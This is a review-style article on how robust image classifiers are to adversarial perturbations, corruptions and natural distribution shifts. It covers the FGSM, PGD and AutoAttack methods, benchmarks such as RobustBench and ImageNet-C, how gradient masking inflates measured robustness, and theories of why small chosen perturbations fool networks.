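# Robustness of image classifiers to distribution shift and perturbations, and how far defences transfer

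## What robustness means for an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns a digital picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Its robustness is how accurate it stays when pictures differ from those used to build it. A classifier can label almost every picture in a standard test correctly and still fail when someone deliberately makes small changes to the pixel values, when fog or sensor noise degrades the picture, or when the picture comes from an unfamiliar source. Researchers have studied these failures closely since 2013, partly because engineers now use classifiers in cars, medical software and face-recognition systems, and partly because people cope easily with most of the same changes.

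### From pixels to a label

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. Each pixel of a colour image has a red, a green and a blue value, usually a whole number from 0 to 255, which programs often rescale to between 0 and 1. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, write the classifier as a function f from a vector of these values to one of k labels. In modern classifiers, f is a neural network. The values pass through many layers of simple arithmetic, and the last layer produces one score per label. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the classifier outputs the label with the highest probability.

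The network's arithmetic depends on many adjustable numbers, the parameters θ. To fit them, engineers assemble a training set of pictures with known labels and choose a loss function L(θ, x, y), which is large when the network assigns a low probability to the true label y of picture x. Training lowers the average loss over the training set in many small steps. Each step computes the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the parameters change) and moves the parameters the opposite way.

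To estimate how well a network will do on new pictures, its developers measure the share of a held-out test set that it labels correctly. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) treats the test set as a random sample of pictures and labels from an underlying distribution D. The error rate on that sample estimates the error rate over all of D, which nobody can compute. With 10,000 test pictures, the 95% confidence interval extends at most about one percentage point either side of the estimate. This interval applies only to D, and it assumes that nobody tuned the network on the test pictures.

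Most robustness research uses two datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes: six animals and four vehicles (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). The images are in colour and measure 32×32 pixels, so each consists of 3,072 numbers. The version of ImageNet that became standard in its yearly competition has 1,000 classes, 120 of them dog breeds, with 1,281,167 photographs for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). The organisers kept the test labels secret, so most papers report accuracy on the validation photographs. Researchers rescale the photographs to a common size, which *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016) gives as 256×256 pixels. At that size each image consists of 196,608 numbers,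 64 times as many as in CIFAR-10.

Recht and colleagues tested how far the promise holds by rebuilding the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets. They went back to the original image sources, followed the original labelling instructions, and gathered 2,000 new pictures for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Every model they tried did worse on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model fell from 83% to 72%. These drops are too large to be due to chance. Years of tuning on the old test sets probably don't explain them either, because later models would then have lost more than earlier ones, and they lost less. Recht and colleagues think the new pictures were slightly harder, since they could recover the old ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidates. On that explanation, the new pictures came from a slightly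 different distribution than D, despite the care taken to reproduce it.

### Three departures from the training distribution

A distribution shift is any difference between the images a classifier is trained on and the images it is used on.

An *adversarial perturbation* is a change to an image, limited in size and chosen to make the classifier err. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives an example in which a network correctly labels an image of a panda, but labels it a wombat after the addition of noise too faint for a person to see.

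A *corruption* is a change to an image that nobody chose in order to fool the model, such as fog in front of the panda or blur from a shaking camera. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) simulates 15 corruptions at five strengths each, grouped as noise, blur, weather and digital effects. For example, Gaussian noise imitates a photograph taken in poor light, and pixelation imitates a small picture that has been enlarged.

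A *natural shift* comes from a new source or style of images, not from altering existing ones. For example, a classifier trained on photographs might receive a pencil sketch of a panda. Other examples are the new test sets of Recht and colleagues and ObjectNet, a collection of objects in varied scenes. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) includes ObjectNet in a large comparison of models.

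Taori and colleagues class both corruptions and adversarial perturbations as "synthetic" shifts because both are made by altering an existing image. Since each altered image has an original to compare it with, experimenters can attribute a drop in accuracy to the alteration. A sketch has no such original, so lower accuracy on sketches may simply mean that they are harder pictures. Some datasets are difficult to classify as either synthetic or natural. ImageNet-A, for example, consists of unmodified photographs from the web, but its makers selected them adversarially, keeping only those that one particular network, a ResNet-50, got wrong.

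Robustness to corruptions and robustness to adversarial perturbations are also measured differently. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as the probability, averaged over corruptions c drawn at random from a set C, that the classifier f still gives a corrupted image its correct label y: E[P(f(c(x)) = y)]. Adversarial robustness is measured on the most harmful change allowed. A classifier can do well on average and badly in the worst case, because harmful changes may be very rare among random ones and still easy to find by deliberate search.

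Statisticians have an older classification of shifts, by which part of the joint distribution of pictures and labels changes. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, set it out:

- In *covariate shift* the pictures change and the correct label for any given picture does not. Their example is a model that engineers trained on scans from one hospital and that doctors use at another, with different equipment.
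- In *label shift* the proportions of the classes change. CIFAR-10 has as many frogs as automobiles, which no roadside camera would record.
- In *concept shift* the rule that connects picture and label changes. CIFAR-10 counts sports utility vehicles as automobiles; a dataset that filed them under trucks would show this shift.

Corruptions are covariate shifts, because a panda in fog is still a panda. Natural shifts are mostly covariate as well, though a new source can also bring different class proportions or labelling habits. Adversarial perturbations are covariate shifts as long as the true label stays the same, but the new distribution of pictures depends on the classifier, since the attacker computes each change from a particular network. The size of the change has to be limited because an attacker who could alter the whole picture could replace the panda with a wombat, and "wombat"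 would then be the correct label.

### How large a change, and by whom

Researchers measure the size of a perturbation with a norm, a rule that turns a list of changes into one number. If an image has three grey pixels with values 100, 150 and 200, and an attacker changes them to 102, 149 and 202, the perturbation δ is (2, −1, 2).

- The L∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any value, here 2.
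- The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3.
- The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, 2 + 1 + 2 = 5.

Now suppose the attacker changes only the first pixel, by 3. All three norms of this second perturbation equal 3, so it is the same size as the first by L2, larger by L∞ and smaller by L1. An L∞ limit permits faint changes spread over the whole picture, while an L1 limit favours strong changes to a few pixels.

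L∞ and L2 limits can allow very different changes to a real image. Taori and colleagues test ImageNet models with limits that include 2/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2, on pixel values from 0 to 1. Shifting every value in a 256×256 colour image by 2/255 stays within the L∞ limit, but the change has an L2 length of about 3.5, seven times the L2 limit. Changing a single colour value by 0.5, half its range, stays within the L2 limit but far exceeds the L∞ limit. Neither set of allowed changes contains the other, so a defence that works within one limit may fail within the other.

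A norm and a limit, written ε (epsilon), are two parts of a *threat model*, which states what an attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows about the classifier. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) represents the norm and limit as a set S of allowed perturbations around each image. The attacker's knowledge matters just as much. A white-box attack uses everything about the network, including its gradients, while a transferred attack is made using a different network and relies on the two making similar mistakes. Accuracy under attack therefore means little unless the threat model is stated. For one CIFAR-10 network that they had trained on attacked images, Mądry and colleagues report 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attacks and about 64% against transferred ones.

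*Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. *Robust accuracy* is the share that it still labels correctly after the strongest attack tried within the threat model. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker can leave an image unchanged. The measured value is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because the attack may have missed changes that would make the classifier fail.

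### Two standard attacks

Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters. An attack holds the parameters fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the pixels, which tells the attacker how to change the picture so that the loss rises. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, does this in one step:

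δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Suppose the gradient for the three-pixel picture is (0.5, −0.1, 2.0) and ε is 2. The signs are (+1, −1, +1), so the attacked picture is (102, 148, 202). The second pixel barely affects the loss, but it moves as far as the third because an L∞ limit applies to each pixel separately, and changing one pixel less doesn't allow a larger change to another. If the loss were exactly linear in the pixels, no allowed change could raise it further. For a linear loss, the best step under an L2 limit follows the gradient, while the best step under an L1 limit changes only the third pixel, by the full amount allowed. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that after the step, the attacker clips any value outside the valid range.

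The loss of a real network curves, so a single long step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps of length α and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)))

Π stands for projection, which returns the picture to the nearest point in the allowed set. For an L∞ limit, this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. If the first pixel was originally 100 and ε is 2, and a step takes it from 102 to 103, the projection returns it to 102. Attackers usually start from a random point within the limit and repeat the search from several such points. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several test images, the final losses clustered closely. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not find points with much higher loss, though they conceded that isolated points of this kind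 could exist.

### How the subject began

Attacks on learned classifiers are older than deep image networks. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and others described how spammers could evade filters by adding innocent words to a message. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) credits Szegedy and colleagues with the first attack on deep image classifiers, in 2013. They picked a wrong label and searched for the smallest change to the image, measured by the L2 norm, that would make the network assign it. This problem is hard to solve exactly, so they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for the wrong label, and adjusted the weight until the network gave that label. The search succeeded on every image they tried. In one figure AlexNet, the best-known image network of the time, labels a column of altered pictures "ostrich", though they look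 the same as the originals.

On handwritten digits, random noise strong enough to make the images hardly readable still left 51% of them correctly classified, while chosen perturbations about a sixteenth as strong left none. The images with chosen perturbations also fooled networks other than the one Szegedy and colleagues had attacked, including networks trained on different pictures. Depending on which network was attacked and which was tested, the second network misclassified between 2% and 87% of the images.

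Goodfellow and colleagues then replaced the slow search with FGSM. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1, it raised one network's error rate to 87%, and the network gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. Some of these early limits were large. The ε of 0.25 they used on handwritten digits is a quarter of the range from black to white, which is defensible only because the digits stay legible. Their ImageNet demonstration used 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. The speed of FGSM made it practical to train networks on attacked images, and in 2017 Mądry and colleagues trained networks on images attacked with PGD.

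Hendrycks and Dietterich observed that many papers had come to use "robustness" to mean only adversarial robustness, and their 2019 benchmarks broadened the term again. ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation images, and ImageNet-P tests whether a network's prediction changes as an image changes slightly from frame to frame. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the error on clean images fell from 43.5% to 23.9%, but the extra error caused by corruptions, measured relative to AlexNet's, barely improved.

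Human vision copes with snow, blur and pixelation, and Taori and colleagues cite experiments in which people were about as accurate on the rebuilt ImageNet test set as on the original. Two questions recur in the research. The first, prompted by human performance, is whether designs borrowed from biological vision, such as filters modelled on the visual cortex or sharp sampling at the centre of gaze, make a classifier more robust. The second is whether a defence works beyond the perturbation it was built for, and the early evidence on this conflicts. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence against L∞ attacks still made predictions much steadier under everyday perturbations, even though attackers had already broken it. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic shifts often carried over little or not at all to natural ones.

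## How robustness is measured and how it gets overestimated

Both questions depend on measurements that are easy to get wrong, usually in the defence's favour.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

An image counts towards true robust accuracy only if the classifier labels it correctly under every allowed perturbation. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) points out that computing this accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for a network with one layer, so no known method stays practical as the problem grows. An attack proves that an image is not robust if it finds a perturbation that fools the classifier, but a failed attack may have missed one. If a classifier labels 90 of 100 images correctly and PGD fools it on 30 of those, the measured robust accuracy is 60%. A better attack that fools it on 10 more would lower the figure to 50%.

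Certification methods instead give a lower bound, by proving that no allowed perturbation can change the label the network gives to certain images. One certified CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and scores 32.64% under attack, so the true value lies between the two. However, it labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. For most networks the provable bound is far too low, so Croce and colleagues report only upper bounds.

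A stronger attack can change how models rank as well as lower their scores. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for PGD and AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, on the same 1,000 ImageNet images, with an L∞ limit of 4/255. Under PGD, a WideResNet-50-2 scored 48.4% and a small transformer, XCiT-S12, scored 46.0%. Under AutoAttack, the WideResNet fell to 42.4%, slightly below the transformer's 43.1%.

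### AutoAttack

PGD has several settings, including the length and number of steps. A poor choice weakens the attack, and the people who choose are often the developers of the defence. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 to remove these choices. It runs four attacks in order, each only on the images that survived the ones before:

1. *Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss.* This version of PGD adjusts its own step length during the search. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the true label.
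2. *Targeted Auto-PGD with the difference of logits ratio.* When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy is almost zero. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten can cause this without changing a single label. The second loss divides one difference between scores by another, so such a multiplication has no effect on it. "Targeted" means that the attack aims for a particular wrong label.
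3. *Targeted FAB.* This attack looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a wrong label, whereas PGD looks for the highest loss within a fixed limit.
4. *Square Attack.* This attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes to square patches and keeps those that help.

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks.

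The software documentation by Croce and colleagues includes a small demonstration on 50 CIFAR-10 images, of which an adversarially trained network labels 46 correctly. An ordinary PGD attack leaves 29 correct, a robust accuracy of 58%. The first part of AutoAttack leaves 27 correct, and Auto-PGD with the second loss fools the network on one more image, which lowers robust accuracy to 52%. Fifty images are too few for a reliable score. On the standard evaluation, the same network has a robust accuracy of 59.53%.

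### RobustBench and its leading entries

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that applies AutoAttack to published defences under white-box threat models. Perturbations are limited to 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and to 4/255 in L∞ for ImageNet. Separate tables rank networks by accuracy on corrupted images.

Croce and colleagues accept a network onto their leaderboard only if its gradients with respect to the pixels are generally nonzero, it always gives the same output for the same picture, and it does not solve an optimisation problem while classifying. Defences that break these rules often make attacks harder to run without making the network much more robust. Entrants must also have a public paper and share the trained network, which the maintainers then test themselves. If anyone finds an attack that reduces a network's accuracy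 further than AutoAttack does, the leaderboard shows the lower accuracy in a second column.

In April 2026 the top RobustBench entry for CIFAR-10 in L∞ was a WideResNet-94-16, a large residual network with a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. Bartoldson and others published it in 2024, along with an estimate, based on scaling laws, of where robustness levels off. They trained it with 300 million additional synthetic images. The network that Mądry and colleagues had measured at 46% has a robust accuracy of 44.04% on RobustBench, and a network with ordinary training has 0%. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 98 defended networks in the RobustBench table, none published after 2024, so better defences may exist that nobody has submitted.

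In May 2026, two large Swin transformers had the highest ImageNet scores among the networks that RobustBench offers for download, a set slightly smaller than its leaderboard. One, from a method called MIMIR, scored 59.68%, and the other, by Liu and others, scored 59.56%. On 5,000 images, the number used in the documentation's example of an ImageNet evaluation, that is a difference of six images, which is too few to say which network is better.

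The leaderboard also shows clean accuracy, but not what the same design would achieve with ordinary training. Bunzel looked up that baseline and found that, where an exact match was available, defended networks were less accurate on clean images by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 (41 networks, L∞) and 8.5 points on ImageNet (30 networks).

### Gradient masking

In gradient masking, harmful perturbations still exist, but the gradients are a poor guide to finding them. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before the network processes the image, and the attacker may change each value by up to 8.

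1. A pixel with the value 110 becomes 96, and so do 109 and 111.
2. Because a tiny change to the pixel has no effect on the rounded value, the loss stays the same and the gradient is zero.
3. PGD moves each pixel by the sign of its gradient. The sign of zero is zero, so the picture doesn't move.
4. The classifier still labels the picture correctly, and the evaluator counts it as robust.
5. The attacker could nevertheless have moved the pixel to 118, which rounds to 128. The network's input would then have changed by 32, four times the limit.

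The usual remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the picture through the real defence but, when computing the gradient, replaces the rounding with a smooth function, such as one that returns its input unchanged. The gradient then shows roughly which way to push each pixel.

Randomness inside a model disrupts the attack in a different way. If a defence adds fresh random noise to the picture each time it classifies it, each gradient is computed for one draw of the noise, and a step that raises the loss for that draw may lower it for the next. Suppose the loss rises with a pixel's value at an average slope of 0.1, and the noise adds +1 or −1 to that slope with equal probability. A single pass gives a slope of 1.1 or −0.9, so PGD moves the pixel the right way only half the time. Over many steps, most of these movements cancel.

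Expectation over Transformation corrects for this by averaging the gradient over n random passes r₁, …, rₙ before every step:

g = (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(θ, x, y; rᵢ)

The random part of the average shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of passes. In the example, its standard deviation is 0.1 after 100 passes, and the average has the right sign more than four times in five. After 1,000 passes, the standard deviation is 0.03 and the sign is almost always right, but each attack step takes 1,000 times as much computation as with a single pass. Croce and colleagues add that averaging is often effective but not always sufficient, and that a random classifier can give the same image different labels on different runs, which changes what robust accuracy means. They exclude random models for these reasons, but accept that randomness can sometimes improve robustness.

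Some masking still gets past these rules. Three entries on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard each add a component to a network that was already robust. Two add MeanSparse, which simplifies a network's internal features, and the third adds a neural ODE, a block that computes its output from a differential equation.

| Original network | Original score | Addition | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, strongest known attack |
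|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | MeanSparse | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 66.56% | Neural ODE block | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Under AutoAttack, all three additions seemed to improve robustness. Auto-PGD with BPDA then lowered both MeanSparse scores, and perturbations computed on the original WideResNet-70-16 lowered the third. Each score ended below that of the network without the addition. These scores are upper bounds on robust accuracy, so they don't prove that the additions did harm, but they leave no evidence that the additions helped. Bunzel still cites the 75.28% figure as the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

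### White-box, transferred and adaptive attacks

AutoAttack uses white-box access in the same way against every defence, while an adaptive attack is designed for a particular one. The attacker works out which component causes ordinary attacks to fail, then changes the loss, the gradient or the search to get around it. Using BPDA against rounding is a simple example. Tailoring an attack takes time and judgement, and the failure of a half-hearted attempt is little evidence that a defence is robust. Croce and colleagues report that Florian Tramèr and others showed in 2020 that new adaptive attacks could break many defences whose developers had already tried their own.

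A black-box attack such as Square Attack uses only the network's outputs. Neither it nor a transferred attack should do better than the best white-box attack, because an attacker with full knowledge of the network can always ignore that knowledge and use the weaker method. If either does better, the white-box attack has failed, as happened with the neural ODE block.

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* summarises a checklist that Nicholas Carlini and others published in 2019, which calls for adaptive attacks, varied attacks and evidence that the attacks have converged. In practice a sound evaluation includes at least these checks:

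- *More steps and more random starts.* If accuracy keeps falling as the search gets longer, the earlier figure was too high.
- *Larger ε, until accuracy reaches zero.* On pixel values from 0 to 1, an L∞ limit of 0.5 allows the attacker to turn every picture into the same plain grey. The classifier gives that grey picture one label, which is correct for only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set. If accuracy is still 40% at this limit, the attack is at fault.
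- *Comparison with black-box and transferred attacks.* AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient-based attacks have finished.
- *An attack designed for the defence*, even if the standard ones seem to work.

Croce and colleagues added the warning because of one defence, k-Winners-Take-All. Its developers had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, but AutoAttack measured 18.50%, with Square Attack responsible for more than 10 points of the drop. When Croce and colleagues restarted Square Attack 30 times instead of running it once, robust accuracy fell to 7.40%. Other defences lost all or nearly all of their robust accuracy, including two published at major conferences, ICCV 2019 and ICLR 2020, which have less than 0.3% on the leaderboard.

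### Measuring robustness to corruptions

Measuring corruption robustness requires no search, so weak attacks are not a problem. The score depends instead on which corruptions the benchmark includes and how it averages them. The 15 types in ImageNet-C, the benchmark by Hendrycks and Dietterich, are:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
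- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

The 15 corruptions, at five severities each, give 75 variants of every validation image. Where possible, the corruptions also vary within each severity, so that no two images have the same fog, for example. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well networks handle corruptions they haven't seen.

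Fog hides more of an object than a change in brightness does, so raw error rates are hard to compare. The corruption error (CE) of a network f on type c therefore divides its errors, added up over the five severities s, by those of AlexNet:

CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, s, c) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, s, c)

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average error over the 15 corruption types, as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7, with errors of 57 on brightness and 89 on glass blur. Croce and colleagues instead use a plain average of accuracy over types and severities.

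A low mCE can just reflect high accuracy on clean images. Relative mCE therefore subtracts each network's clean error from each of its corruption errors before dividing. Suppose AlexNet's errors on some corruption are 60, 70, 80, 90 and 95% (a sum of 395), and a newer network's are 40, 50, 65, 80 and 90% (a sum of 325). The newer network's corruption error is 325/395, or 82%. If the clean errors are 43.5% and 23.9%, as they are for AlexNet and ResNet-50, its relative corruption error is (325 − 119.5)/(395 − 217.5), or 116%. The newer network makes fewer mistakes on corrupted images, but it loses more accuracy to corruption than AlexNet does.

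Averaging over types also assumes that the 15 types measure different things. In *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) tested this by training one network on each corruption and checking whether it also resisted the others. Suppose that under motion blur an ordinary network keeps 40% of its clean accuracy, a network trained on motion blur keeps 80%, and one trained on defocus blur keeps 70%. Training on defocus blur then provides 30 of the 40 points gained by training on motion blur itself, a ratio of 0.75. The overlapping score averages this ratio with the one for training on motion blur and testing on defocus blur, and counts a negative result as zero.

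The noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression overlapped substantially in both network designs tested. Three noises, four blurs and pixelation make up eight of the 15 corruption types, so an average over all 15 can count the same improvement several times. A training method called ANT improved corruption error by 21 points on these eight types and by 5 on the other seven. AugMix, another method, improved it by 15 and 8 points. Averaged over all 15 types, ANT is ahead by about two points, even though AugMix helped more on the seven less related types.

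Laugros and colleagues also found that two corruptions, a uniform border around the picture and a uniform square over part of it, overlapped with none of the benchmark's 15. Three of the four robust networks they tested, including the one trained with ANT, did worse on both than an ordinary ResNet-50. A better mCE therefore does not guarantee better robustness to corruptions outside the benchmark.

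Averaging over severities hides another kind of reversal, in which the ranking of methods changes as the noise gets stronger. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, added ten levels of Gaussian noise to handwritten digits. They trained networks on clean digits and the mildest level, using ordinary training and more than 20 methods designed to generalise better, then tested the networks that did best at level 4 on stronger noise. Among small networks, the CAD method had 94.1% accuracy at level 4 and the Mixup method 93.2%. At level 5 CAD had 78.7% and Mixup 84.1%, and at level 6 the gap was more than ten points.

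CAD's lead at level 4 was within the variation between training runs, so the reversal rests on a small difference. But the later gap is large, and the level 4 results did not predict it. With the much larger ResNet-50, ordinary training and a method called spectral decoupling were almost equal at level 4 (97.4% and 97.8%) but 22 points apart at level 6. Noisy digits are an easy and artificial test, though Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern in CIFAR-10 images altered to look like photographs taken in poor light. Results for each severity are therefore more informative than a single average.

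### Measuring robustness to natural shifts

For ImageNet classifiers, the main natural-shift test sets are ImageNetV2 (Recht and colleagues' rebuilt test set), ObjectNet, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet classes. For CIFAR-10, they include CIFAR-10.1 (a rebuilt test set) and CINIC-10, which uses pictures from another source.

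Accuracy on these sets is simple to compute and difficult to interpret. Croce and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 networks with higher robust accuracy also did better on CIFAR-10.1 and CINIC-10, but those networks often had higher clean accuracy too, and that alone could explain the result. Taori and colleagues separate the two with *effective robustness*. They fit a curve to ordinary networks that predicts accuracy on the shifted set from clean accuracy, and subtract the prediction from what a network actually achieves:

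effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted set − accuracy predicted from clean accuracy

Suppose ordinary networks with 70% clean accuracy get 58% on a set of sketches, and those with 80% get 69%. On a straight line between these points, 75% clean accuracy corresponds to 63.5% on the sketches. (Real fits use a transformed scale, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%.) If a defended network with 75% clean accuracy gets 66% on the sketches, its effective robustness is 2.5 points. An ordinary network with 80% clean accuracy does better on the sketches, at 69%, but its effective robustness is zero because it is on the line.

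A defence can have positive effective robustness and still not be worth using. If a defence lowers a network's clean accuracy from 80% to 60% and its accuracy on sketches from 69% to 52%, the effective robustness is 5 percentage points, because the line predicts 47% on sketches at 60% clean accuracy. But the defence has still lowered accuracy on sketches by 17 percentage points, so evaluations also need to report the change in accuracy on the shifted set.

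## Why small chosen perturbations change the answer

A classifier divides the space of all possible images into regions, each with one label. The border between two regions is a decision boundary, and an adversarial perturbation moves an image across it. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) describes boundaries that lie far from an image in most random directions but very close to it in a few others. This is true of virtually every image and network. Explanations differ on why the close directions exist.

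### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues begin with a linear classifier, which multiplies each of its n input values by a weight and adds the products to get a score. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, where w is the list of weights. If the weights have an average size of m, an FGSM step of size ε changes the score by ε·m·n. The change grows with n, even though no input value moves by more than ε.

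Many ImageNet networks take images of 224×224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values in total. Suppose every weight is 0.01 or −0.01 and each value changes by 1/255.

- If the attacker chooses the signs, the score shifts by 150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 5.9.
- If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel. The typical shift is √150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 0.015.

The chosen change shifts the score 388 times as much as the random one, though both have the same size in every norm. In a two-class model that converts its score to a probability with the logistic function, a shift of 5.9 raises the probability of a class from 5% to 95%, while a shift of 0.015 leaves it at about 5%.

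Deep networks are nonlinear, but engineers build them largely from parts that behave linearly over wide ranges, because such networks are easier to train. To look for signs of this behaviour, Goodfellow and colleagues moved a handwritten digit step by step along the FGSM direction and plotted a deep network's ten class scores. The scores followed nearly straight lines. The wrong label persisted over a wide range of ε, so misclassified images fill broad regions rather than tiny scattered pockets that a slightly longer or shorter step would miss.

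The same argument may also explain why attacks transfer. If networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, changing an image in a direction that causes errors in one should cause errors in another. Goodfellow and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits to attack a deep network, then tested two simpler models on the same images. When the deep network and a linear classifier were both wrong, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for the other model, which is highly nonlinear because its units respond only near a stored pattern.

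A classifier can be nearly linear and have many inputs without being fragile. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes a toy task with CIFAR-sized images, all black (values near −1) or all white (values near 1). A linear classifier can solve it and withstand L∞ attacks up to ε = 0.9. The attacker's changes add up over 3,072 values, but so does the difference between the classes. A shift of 5.9 changes a label only if the original score was within 5.9 of the boundary, so the linear argument is incomplete without an explanation of why natural images score so close to the boundary. Tanay and Griffin (2016) proposed that the boundary tilts until it lies close to the images along directions in which they hardly vary.

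Curvature also matters. PGD would do no better than FGSM against a perfectly linear network, so *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) cites PGD's greater success as evidence that linearity doesn't fully explain adversarial examples.

### Patterns that predict the label but that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, look for the cause in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks, and rescale it to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. With two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, they distinguish:

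- a *useful* feature, which agrees with the label on average: E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ above zero
- a *robust* feature, which still agrees after the worst allowed perturbation: E[min y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ above zero
- a *useful, non-robust* feature, which agrees with the label on unaltered images but not under attack.

Suppose that y·f(x) averages 0.3 and an attacker can lower it by 0.5 on every image. The average falls to −0.2, so the feature now points to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, even one that people don't notice or that an attacker can reverse.

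Ilyas and colleagues analyse two classes that each follow a bell-shaped distribution. A small example of this kind shows how a classifier can be both accurate and fragile. Suppose each image consists of two measurements, a and b, which average 1 and 0.05 in one class and −1 and −0.05 in the other. The standard deviation is 0.5 for a and 0.01 for b. Measurement b separates the classes almost perfectly, since its averages lie five standard deviations either side of zero, whereas a alone gives 2.3% errors. The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its average divided by its variance, so its score is 4a + 500b. A typical image of the first class scores 4 + 25 = 29. If an attacker lowers b by 0.1, the score falls to −21 and the image is misclassified, even though the class averages are about 2 apart. A classifier that used only a would make 3.6% errors under an attack of the same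 size. The most accurate classifier is vulnerable because the distances that matter for telling the classes apart differ from the L2 distance that limits the attacker. Measurement b is also an example of Tanay and Griffin's direction in which images hardly vary.

To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set with labels that look wrong:

1. They trained an ordinary network.
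2. For each training image they chose a target class, and perturbed the image slightly until the network assigned it to that class.
3. They stored the perturbed image under the target label. A perturbed dog still looks like a dog to a person but might now carry the label "cat".
4. They trained a new network on these images alone, then tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

One version used random targets. The other used a fixed rule that gave every image in a given class the same wrong label. The experiments used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer and broader classes.

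| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, wrong labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The test is harder with the fixed rule. If every dog is labelled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will classify unaltered dogs as cats and score close to zero. Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The new network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also occurs in unaltered images of the target class.

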